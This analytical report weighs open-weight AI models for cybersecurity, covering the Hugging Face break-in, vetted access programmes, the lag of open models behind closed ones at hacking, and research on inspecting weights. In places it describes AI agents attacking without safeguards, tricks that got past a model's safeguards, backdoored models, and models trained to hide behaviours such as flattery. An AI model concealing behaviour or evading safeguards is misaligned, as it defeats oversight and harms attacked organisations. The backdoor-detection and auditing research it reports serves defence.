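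Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it had an interest in giving this account. But OpenAI, which the account reflects badly on, confirmed that Hugging Face had used its own open-source models for the investigation. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work", because the same skills serve attack and defence. The refusals were a foreseeable result of that policy.

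### What the investigation required

Because Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 locally, no provider could refuse the work or suspend its account halfway through, and the attack data, including credentials, never left the company. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that open models allowed the team to work "without asking anyone's permission". A closed provider could deal with the refusals by relaxing its safeguards for customers it trusts, but it would find it harder to let them keep their data in-house without giving them the weights.

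The incident gives less support to the second premise, that defenders need comparable capabilities. Forlini cites a report that put GLM-5.2, released in mid-June, level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The attacking models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which is newer than GPT-5.5, and an even stronger model. Hugging Face therefore seems to have reconstructed the attack using GLM-5.2, a weaker model than those that carried it out.

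But the signatories also want defenders to "simulate" attacks, which means looking for the flaws an attacker would find. This may be harder than reading logs. A weaker model could miss flaws that a stronger one would exploit, so the demand for comparable capability is more plausible for this task. The Hugging Face incident provides no evidence on this point.

The incident is more useful as an argument against banning Chinese models. Sherman (2026) argues in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that under such a ban Hugging Face would have had only the American models that had already failed it. This is slightly too strong, since Hugging Face could have tried an American open model, but nobody has shown that one would have worked. Banning a model that is already public takes it away from law-abiding defenders but not from criminals. Amodei agrees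 in his July reply, published by Anthropic, that a ban on use by American businesses would do nothing about misuse because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

Hugging Face's experience is much weaker evidence that the weights of the strongest models should be open. It needed one good model that it could run itself, and it had one. Publishing the weights of Fable or GPT-5.6 Sol would have given it a better model, but would also have given that model to everyone else, including attackers.

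### Vetted access to closed models

Developers can also keep a model's weights private and relax its safeguards for customers they have vetted. The signatories do not discuss this option, although several of them had used it for months. Nvidia, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation were among the launch partners for Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026. The project gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had withheld from the public, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model.

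Glasswing started with about 50 partners, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced roughly 150 more in June, from over 15 countries. According to Anthropic's count, reported in The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), the project found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. For these organisations, at least, the third premise is false, because a closed service gave them one of the strongest models available.

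OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. Both companies have widened access since July, but OpenAI admitted Hugging Face only after the break-in. The table shows the tiers as of around the start of December, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and OpenAI's access rules.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Identity check; decision within a target of two days |
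| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Up to 75 users; target of two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Break-in tests of critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 users; review with the US government, no target time |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individual adults | Incident response, malware analysis, checking patches | The newest models keep their standard safeguards |
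| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security tests, vulnerability research | The strongest cyber model needs separate approval |

How often the safeguards block security work depends heavily on the access tier. The Hacker News reports a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 security tasks. Without special access, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, as many as it did without safeguards. The tasks were presumably offensive, which the Defense tier is supposed to stop, so the test does not measure how often an incident responder would still be blocked. Anthropic warns approved users to expect some refusals of legitimate work.

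Hugging Face's investigation would now fall within both Defense Access and Daybreak Blue. But a company that applies in the middle of an attack could wait two days for permission to start a job that Hugging Face finished in hours. It has to apply before an attack, just as it would have to set up a local model beforehand.

Even an approved company would give up some confidentiality. Anthropic requires members without an exemption to let it retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse, and OpenAI does not automatically waive retention. Anthropic is developing an option for eligible customers to store the data on infrastructure they control, which would reduce the loss of confidentiality but is not yet generally available.

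### Who gets in, and who decides

Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Three months later, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reported 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces. The companies' access programmes would have to be many times larger to meet the need Anthropic estimated.

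The entry requirements favour established firms. A small security-testing company without a recognised accreditation can get Red Team Access from Anthropic only if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can show evidence of recent work. An independent researcher cannot apply for that tier. These rules make sense for a provider trying to keep criminals out, but they will also exclude some capable defenders, and an open model has no such entry test.

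Both companies are trying to reach everyone else through finished products. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) described tools that run the model in the background and return only a patch or an alert. Customers cannot instruct the model directly, so they cannot ask it to write an attack. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) described a similar arrangement, in which security firms use the models on their clients' behalf without giving the clients access.

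This probably suits a small bank better than model weights would. It is less useful to a team that needs to ask an unexpected question during an attack, as Hugging Face's team did.

Money is less of an obstacle than it was. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, with priority for water utilities, power companies, local governments, community banks and others with small security teams. It aims for these organisations to use the $1 billion within six months and has made no commitments beyond that.

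The developers decide who gets access, but not always alone. Earlier in 2026 the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend Mythos to about 70 more companies, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration had begun to decide which companies could use the latest models. A White House official denied this and said such decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

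The rules were not much clearer in August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish its framework for early access, and that it was unclear who would count as a "trusted partner" or whether any foreign government could qualify. Security teams had already seen access end suddenly in June, when Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all customers after a government directive, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes.

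Defenders outside the United States have particular reason to worry about losing access to a model. Once a hospital in another country has downloaded a model, nobody can switch it off. Amodei counts this permanence among the dangers of open weights, but it gives the hospital a reason to rely on them. Even a generous and well-run vetted access program can fail to offer the same permanence.

### When both sides have the same model

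Even if all three premises are true, attackers get the published weights too, and Amodei thinks they could well gain more from them than defenders do. The Hugging Face incident cannot settle this disagreement because nobody in it attacked with published weights. The attackers were closed models running without their usual safeguards, and the defender used an open model.

Defenders have some advantages. They can inspect their own source code and logs, test a program before releasing it, and fix a flaw in widely used software once for everyone. A capable model makes each of these jobs easier. But the advantage of seeing the code may be shrinking, since OpenAI concluded from the July incident that advanced models can find new ways into real systems without source code. An attacker also needs only one way in. Most of the agents' thousands of actions against Hugging Face failed, but the agents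 still got in, because a failed attempt takes an AI agent little effort.

The speed of repairs matters more than the speed of discovery. Anthropic wrote in June that the bottleneck had become verifying, disclosing and patching the flaws its models find. OpenAI also says that fixing flaws is harder than finding them. The 129,000 vulnerabilities from Glasswing therefore represent work to be done as much as protection gained. Models can also write patches, but The Hacker News cites research by the companies 1Password and Veracode showing that these patches can introduce new flaws, so someone competent still has to check them.

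Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, examined 300 vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic or Glasswing and found that attackers had exploited only two. This is somewhat reassuring, since many flaws are evidently of little use to criminals or get repaired in time. But defenders found these flaws first, with a model that most attackers did not have. The low figure may partly reflect that head start. If so, it is weak evidence of what would happen if both sides received such a model at the same time.

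The best argument for vetted access is that it gives defenders a head start. If a developer publishes a powerful model's weights without warning, a large software company might scan its products and issue fixes within days, but a water utility that uses those products could be attacked before the fixes arrive. If the software company gets the model some months earlier, the utility may only have to install an update.

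This head start is temporary. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models of Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. The head start therefore justifies delaying the publication of weights, but not withholding them forever. It also helps only if defenders use the time, and an organisation outside the programmes can do so only through its suppliers.

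Small organisations may lack the staff and hardware to run open-weight models, which complicates the letter's claim that open weights make defence available to all. Hugging Face had engineers who could run a large model and the machines to run it on. In a comment on the company's disclosure, one reader asked whether teams without an expensive server were "flapping in the breeze". Another replied that GLM-5.2 would run on four of Nvidia's small Spark computers, which many businesses could afford.

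A small team would struggle to run Kimi K3 on its own hardware, because the recommended setup has 64 accelerators. The team could rent time on the model from a hosting company and might avoid the refusals, but it would again have to send its logs to an outsider. A utility with no security staff can do little with either kind of model until somebody builds it into a service.

Amodei wants rigorous testing before release to determine who benefits. Such tests are worth having because they can show what a model would add to an attacker's abilities. But the balance between attack and defence also depends on how quickly thousands of hospitals, utilities and volunteer programmers will install their patches, which these tests cannot show.

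## How close open-weight models come to the strongest models at cyberattack

In tests since July 2026, open-weight models have been several months behind the strongest closed models at carrying out cyberattacks. This lag matters to both sides of the security argument because a weaker open-weight model is less useful to both attackers and defenders.

### Four to seven months behind

The British AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' cyber abilities since 2023. In July 2026 it published its first comparison of open and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The paper covers GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used in its investigation, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Each looked like the strongest open model when it came out.

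The institute first tested the models on 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill such as cryptography or reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). The easiest 18 suit a technical person who knows little about security, and the hardest 8 require more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months before it. V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

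AISI then tested whether the models could carry out a whole attack on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An intruder has to complete 32 steps in sequence to get through it, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4-Pro and had never been among the best closed models at hacking.

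AISI gives this second result less weight because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI also cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks the skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan. In *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark takes the longer lag on whole attacks as a sign that open models sometimes generalise less well than their other scores suggest.

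Together, the results put open models 4 to 7 months behind the strongest models. In internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months. Findings from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) support both estimates. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also puts that model's cyber ability level with Opus 4.6. For late 2025, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, then the best Chinese model, solved 40% of a set of hacking exercises called Cybench, against 73.5% for the older GPT-5. The gap has probably narrowed, but the two ranges overlap and the newer one rests on only two open models.

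The open models were also much cheaper to run:

| Cost of | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network attack of 100 million tokens | $46 | $85 | $1.19 | $85 |
| One short task that both models in the pair always solved | $6.12 | $15.17 | $0.28 | $12.50 |

AISI calculated these figures from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models through other providers, so an attacker's costs could differ. For the price of one attempt at a network attack with Opus 4.5, an attacker could make about 70 with V4-Pro. The extra attempts would help with steps that V4-Pro completes occasionally, but not with steps it can never complete.

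### Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 performed "significantly below" the newest closed models and above GLM-5.2. The institutes published the assessment on 23 July, the day before the letter. K3's weights were not yet out, and its hosting arrangements limited the institutes to a few tests.

ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and measures how far the model gets in turning each one into a working attack. Crashing the program is an early stage. The final stage, arbitrary code execution, lets an attacker take over the target. K3 scored 32% overall and GLM-5.2 24%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen,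 2026). K3 did not reach the final stage for any of the flaws, and the best models reached it for 20 on average.

The institutes also ran K3 on The Last Ones, where it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the most reliable closed models had completed it in six and seven out of ten. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gives it a way in.

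Ten attempts is a small sample, so one success is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10%, ten attempts would have a 65% chance of producing at least one success. A real attacker could not count on this, though, because nine failed attempts would probably set off alarms. The simulated network has no active defenders and no penalty for triggering alerts, and its designers deliberately left a path through it.

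K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, so the results fairly compare the models' abilities but not what a criminal could get each model to do. Anyone with the hardware can use K3's full ability, whereas the public versions of the closed models block much offensive work, as Opus 5.5 did in the test described in the previous section. An attacker who cannot get past such safeguards may therefore find K3 more useful than the stronger closed models.

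In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security firm Irregular ran its own copy of K3 on three sets of tests and found much the same pattern. K3 did well on self-contained technical tasks. It was also the first open model Irregular had seen solve a problem in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. Every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on that set at the end of 2025, and closed models began solving its problems only in early 2026. On the hardest set, which requires finding new flaws in real software, K3 made progress but solved no problems. Irregular attributes the remaining gap mostly to K3's unreliability on long tasks and less to a lack of security knowledge.

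### The lag as preparation time

AISI cares about how many months pass between a new hacking ability appearing in a closed model and an open model matching it, because that lag is the defenders' head start.

A defender has less time to prepare fixes than the full lag, because it can't start until it gains access to the closed model, and customers then need time to install the fixes. If a closed model comes out in April and an open one matches it in September, a software company that gets access in April has five months to prepare fixes and get them installed. One that gets access in July has two months, and if it spends six weeks writing and testing patches, its customers have about two weeks to install them.

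In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. With the lag of 4 to 7 months, an open model would reach similar strength between August and November 2026. With the older lag of 6 to 10 months, it would do so between October 2026 and February 2027. AISI warned against treating its result as a forecast, because it had measured how open models caught up with closed models from February and earlier, and nobody knew whether they could match the April jumps as quickly.

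### GLM-5.3 arrives in August

The early end of the range turned out to be about right. On 14 August Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model has 320 billion parameters. That is about a ninth of K3's size, so many more people can afford to run it.

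The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many security tests into one index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a score of 160 for GLM-5.3, just below GPT-5.5 at 162 and Mythos Preview at 165. The best closed models had reached 171 by then. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests, so a difference of two points means little.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the lag on the same index. Its estimate is higher than AISI's, but Epoch and AISI count from different dates. AISI counts from one model's release to the other's, and by that method GLM-5.3 trailed models of similar strength by about four to five months. Epoch's figure is consistent with counting back from October, when GLM-5.3 was already two months old. Counted that way, an open model's lag grows every month until a better one replaces it, so the figure depends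 partly on when it is measured.

In Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived", and that GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks by itself. In their simulated tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They conclude that the release significantly increased what malicious actors can do, though defenders can benefit too. Anthropic sells a competing closed product, but Japan's AI Safety Institute also found a large advance. It measured GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code at more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026), a Japanese news article.

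Irregular's results suggest a wider gap between open models and the strongest ones. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but the leading closed models did better.

In Epoch's most worrying experiment, an open-weight model built attacks from published security fixes, so it did not have to discover the flaws itself. Firefox's developers publish the code of a fix before the updated browser reaches users, and an attacker can study the fix to work out what was wrong. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*,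 describe this as a controlled test and put the number of Firefox users at over 200 million. In one of the attacks, the attacker could copy files from a user's computer if the user just visited a web page.

Finding flaws first gives defenders little protection here, because attackers can learn of a flaw from the published fix. The risk depends on the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, was one of the letter's first signatories. A criminal would still have to get people to visit the malicious page before they updated their browsers, and then find a way to profit from their files.

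### Attacks outside the laboratory

Criminals and spies do not need a frontier model to benefit from AI. Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reported in late August that hackers tied to the Chinese state were using DeepSeek and other open models for routine work and to develop advanced malicious software. TeamT5, a research firm in Taiwan, found that these groups had more than doubled their number of attacks since they began using AI. The models they used were well below the American frontier. Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* also argues that open models are already extremely useful for various offensive tasks.

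TeamT5's finding shows that hackers use open models in real attacks, but not how much harm publishing the weights has added. The researchers could not always identify the model behind an attack. The groups may also have grown or changed their targets over the same period, and Chinese state hackers might be able to get a Chinese model even if its developer never published it. Publishing weights probably adds more risk from criminals without such connections, whom TeamT5's count does not cover.

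Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports another case, in which suspected Chinese actors used autonomous AI against several government bodies in an Asian country in mid-August. Booz Allen does not name the model, so the case is evidence about AI attacks in general, not about open-weight models.

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) makes the main case that the danger has been exaggerated. Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on AI, pointed out in early autumn that GLM-5.3 was by all measures as capable as Mythos and that its weights had been public for over a month, yet there was "little public evidence that much has changed". He concluded that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos itself had leaked in April, with more attacks but no sudden disaster.

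A rush of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software followed, along with more reported hacks, and people in the industry called it "Black October". On 30 October Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his view but was "nervous about it". The disclosures do not settle the matter, because defenders were also using AI to look for flaws, so some of the disclosures must reflect their success, and a published flaw does not come with a record of which model found it.

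Misuse of open models is also harder to detect than misuse of closed ones, because no developer can watch what people do with GLM-5.3 on a private server. Investigators usually have to infer from the traces of an attack that the intruder used AI at all, so the public record probably understates the misuse of open models. Lambert's observation is still some evidence against large-scale harm, because attacks that crippled hospitals or power grids would have been visible whichever model the attackers used, though smaller increases in fraud or theft could easily go unnoticed.

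### Parity and risk move together

The signatories want defenders to have "comparable capabilities", but open models lag the strongest closed models by several months, which is evidence that they don't provide this. A defender using GLM-5.2 in July had a weaker model than the closed ones that had attacked Hugging Face. The lag also limited the harm from releasing open models. K3 had failed to build any complete exploit in the joint test, so publishing it helped attackers less than its general reputation suggested. The signatories could have cited that result, which was a day old when their letter appeared and was better evidence against hasty restrictions than anything they included.

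As open models catch up with the strongest models, they become more useful to defenders and more dangerous when attackers use them. Nobody can consistently argue both that open models are strong enough to match attackers' tools and that they are too weak to add much risk. The 2024 judgment that cyber risk was low and the July result for K3 were reassuring because of what models could not yet do, and GLM-5.3 partly undermined that reassurance within weeks.

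Open-weight models may not help attackers and defenders equally at every level of ability. If defensive work such as Hugging Face's log analysis requires less ability than a complete attack, models somewhat below the frontier are the most likely to help defenders more than attackers, and the case for publishing weights gets weaker as models approach the frontier. Nobody has measured at what level of ability this change occurs.

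Moonshot has voluntarily begun to limit its models' hacking ability. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. It announced the model on 24 October, with the weights to follow by 4 November. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal hacking test, which was better than its predecessor but below the 90.5% scored by a similar version without the measures.

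Developers can deliberately weaken a model at hacking, which makes the future lag in that ability harder to predict from general progress. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind the strongest closed models on 3 December, but it measured general ability, and Moonshot had deliberately weakened the model at hacking. Other developers may not do the same. Z.AI spent two weeks on additional tests and safeguards, then released a model that was better at hacking than any earlier open model.

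Moonshot says it does not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It can easily keep this promise while closed models stay ahead, even if each new open model is more dangerous than the last.

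## Whether outside scrutiny makes AI models safer

Nvidia and its co-signatories also argue that openness makes AI models safer. They write that open-source software showed how "transparency can be more secure than obscurity", and they apply the same reasoning to AI. Programmers know this as the "many eyes" argument, from a line in Eric Raymond's 1997 essay on the Linux community: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* also applies the argument to AI, describing a worldwide community in which people in one city refine a technique from another within weeks.

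Outside scrutiny has a good record in cryptography. Since the nineteenth century, cryptographers have assumed that an enemy will learn how a cipher works, so they design ciphers to stay secure as long as the key is secret. They trust the ciphers that have survived years of public attack.

### How a software bug gets fixed

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, the encryption library that much of the web relied on. Its repair in 2014 went through four steps:

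1. Someone found the bug. Neel Mehta, a Google engineer, was reading OpenSSL's code. He saw that a server would echo a visitor's message at whatever length the visitor claimed it had, and would fill the gap from its own memory, which could hold passwords.
2. He reported it privately to the people who maintained OpenSSL.
3. They wrote a patch, a few lines that checked the length and left the rest of the program alone.
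4. Server operators installed the new version.

But the bug had been in released versions for two years. OpenSSL protected a large share of the world's secure websites, yet it had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Hardly anyone read the code, though it was public. A Finnish security firm, Codenomicon, found the same bug at about the same time with its testing tools, which use a method that can also work on software whose code is secret. Afterwards the Linux Foundation, later one of the letter's first signatories, raised money from large technology companies to maintain OpenSSL and similar projects.

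Ten years later, an attacker took advantage of the same shortage of reviewers. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years helping the lone volunteer who maintained xz, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux, and became a maintainer too. In early 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that could have given the attacker control of a great many servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it about a month later after noticing that logins on a test machine took half a second too long.

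Freund was not reviewing xz when he became suspicious, but he could then take the tool apart and trace the delay to its cause, which would have been much harder with a closed product. The case supports openness, but it gives little support to the idea that people read popular code. Jia Tan had also hidden the harmful code in binary test files, which nobody expects to be able to read. A model's weights file consists entirely of data that is unreadable in the same way.

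The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar point about open-weight models. A larger pool of testers is more likely to find a flaw, but is not guaranteed to. Tse and colleagues, whose framework comes partly from a developer of open models, write that the benefit is "not automatic" and depends on people having the skills and coordination to act on what they find.

### What changes when the file holds weights

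Because nobody can read weights as they read code, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares open-weight models with proprietary desktop software, which customers can install and run without seeing the source code. It compares models with open-source software only if their training data and code are also released. The comparison with proprietary software slightly understates how open these models are, since people can retrain a model far more easily than they can alter a compiled program, but it is more accurate than the signatories' analogy.

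Researchers have begun to find some faults by examining a model's weights directly. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for the phrase that sets off a backdoored model, one that behaves normally until the phrase appears. Khilar fixed a statistical rule in advance and applied it to the weights without running the models. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the rule's top candidate from the whole vocabulary was part of the trigger phrase. However, the models were very small (Kimi K3 is nearly 8,000 times the size of one of them), and Khilar also found ways for an attacker to defeat the method.

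Microsoft has built a scanner that draws text from a suspect model and searches it for fragments of the poisoned training data. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with backdoors that always produce the same response, and none of 13 clean models. The largest of these models had 14 billion parameters.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's basic idea on a subtler backdoor, triggered by an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor, and that sample would not have triggered it. So far, inspection works best on crude backdoors in modest models, and a competent saboteur would avoid planting a crude backdoor.

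Reporting a fault in an open model is also less useful. Mehta's report stayed private until the patch was ready, so that attackers would not learn of the hole before server operators could close it. A researcher who finds a way round an open model's safeguards gains much less by waiting, because the developer cannot change the copies people already have. Publishing the finding can also expose other models. Kapoor and colleagues list a 2023 study in which attacks developed on open models also worked on closed ones. Attackers can therefore use open models to prepare attacks on closed ones, but outsiders can also use them to warn closed developers about weaknesses they may have missed.

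The analogy with open-source software is weakest when it comes to fixing flaws. OpenSSL's maintainers could repair Heartbleed by changing a few lines of code, but a model's bad habit usually has no single location in its weights. Developers mostly train the model on examples of better behaviour. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) warns that this can leave the underlying problem in place and introduce new ones. Researchers can also edit a particular belief in the weights, but Casper and colleagues report that such edits often fail to carry over to related situations and can disturb other beliefs.

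*LLM Forensics* (2026), a study from the French research institute Inria, tested a local repair on models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when they met a fixed trigger. It broke the models' internal activity down into separate features and found some that identified the trigger almost perfectly. Features that detect the trigger do not necessarily control the language change, so disabling them may not fix the fault. Disabling certain other features did suppress the language change. This is encouraging, but the fault was simple and the researchers knew what they were looking for.

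Finally, users have to install the fix. The developer of an open model can only offer a new download, and anyone who has fine-tuned the old version must fine-tune the new one too, so many will put it off. Tse and colleagues add that when many products are built on the same few open models, they all inherit the same unrepaired flaws.

Whether this matters depends on whom the fault endangers. If a model writes insecure code or contains a backdoor, the people running it are at risk and have a reason to update, just as server operators did in 2014. If a simple trick makes the model help with an attack, the attacker has no such reason and will keep using the old version. Outside scrutiny can therefore protect the users of an open model fairly well, but it helps other people mainly by warning them and improving the next model.

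### Research that needs the weights

The signatories have a stronger case when they rely on what researchers do with open weights rather than on the analogy. AISI says that some kinds of safety research require access to weights, including some of the work done by its own Model Transparency team. The clearest example is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Researchers record the model's internal activity, change it and see how the output changes.

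Testing a model only through its answers can show that a fault exists, but it can't rule one out. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* gives the example of a model that might tailor its answers to please conservative or liberal users. An auditor could ask a thousand questions, find nothing and still have missed one that would expose the tailoring. Showing that the model's internal activity contained no trace of the user's politics would be much stronger evidence that the model doesn't do this.

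Researchers also need a model that stays the same. Kapoor and colleagues point out that closed developers regularly retire models, after which nobody can repeat experiments done on them. A closed service's filters can also block research, much as they blocked Hugging Face's investigation. For example, one team studying online behavior needed a model that would produce toxic posts, because real people write them.

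*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the most informative recent test of inspection methods, used 56 versions of Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers trained each version to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to admit it. An AI agent then investigated every version 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses at the hidden behaviour each time. The researchers counted an investigation as a success if any of the ten guesses was right.

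| Tool the agent had besides ordinary chat | Needs access to the model's internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, outside the chat format | No | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply for it | No | 51.6% |
| Pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

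In the three most successful set-ups, a second AI model supplied a wide range of prompts. Tools for inspecting the model's internals did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models, but elsewhere they made little difference or lowered it.

This result weakens the claim that people must see a model's internals to find its faults. It is consistent with *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which treats querying a model as the minimum access an auditor needs and notes that such tests show how the system behaves. But Sheshadri and colleagues needed the weights to create the 56 models. Anyone with the weights can also use all three successful tools, while users of a closed service need the provider's permission.

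Nearly all of the team worked at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, so Anthropic, which did not sign the letter, was relying on a signatory's open weights for its safety research. Closed models also benefit from such work. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update published that November, says that closed developers frequently adopt techniques first developed on open models.

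Sheshadri and colleagues also published their models, including smaller versions built on Alibaba's Qwen 3 14B, which allowed a later check. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested 13 of the models against criteria fixed in advance. A model passed if it showed its supposed behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts designed to bring it out, and did so clearly more often than the original Qwen. Only 7 passed. The comparison with Qwen suggests that the 13 models were the smaller versions, so the figures in the table may well still hold. Still, the check supports the many-eyes argument, since being able to download a safety benchmark let people find a weakness in it.

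Most of these studies look for faults, so they don't contradict Amodei's point, in Anthropic's reply to the letter, that open weights do not necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. Open weights have clearly helped researchers find faults, but have helped much less with developing fixes that last once other people have the model. Some research using open weights has shown how easily fine-tuning removes a model's refusals.

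### What the weights leave out

A model's weights do not show where a behaviour came from. Researchers need the training data to find out whether the model exaggerates the biases in that data, or whether it scored well on a test because it had seen the questions during training. Kapoor and colleagues note that most open developers release neither the data nor the intermediate versions of the model that would help researchers investigate.

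Training data can reveal problems that nobody would find in the weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* describes how researchers examining widely used training sets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. With the data, they could also look for text planted to create a backdoor.

Experiments on what causes a model's behavior are harder still. A researcher who suspects that certain documents taught a model to deceive people would want to retrain it without them. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), which argues for fully open models, says that access to weights alone "severely restricts" such work, because rebuilding a model on different data takes materials and training recipes that the developer may have kept private. Retraining a frontier model would also be enormously expensive, so not everyone could afford the experiment even if the developer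 published the data.

If the signatories took their analogy with open-source software literally, they would have to call for much more than open weights. In the letter they ask the government to invest in shared datasets, but they do not ask developers to disclose the data used to train their models.

### Access without publication

A developer can let outsiders study a model's internals without letting everyone download it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* describes several ways to do this. Auditors could run experiments through a research interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. They could also work on the developer's premises under confidentiality agreements, much as financial auditors handle sensitive records. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities.

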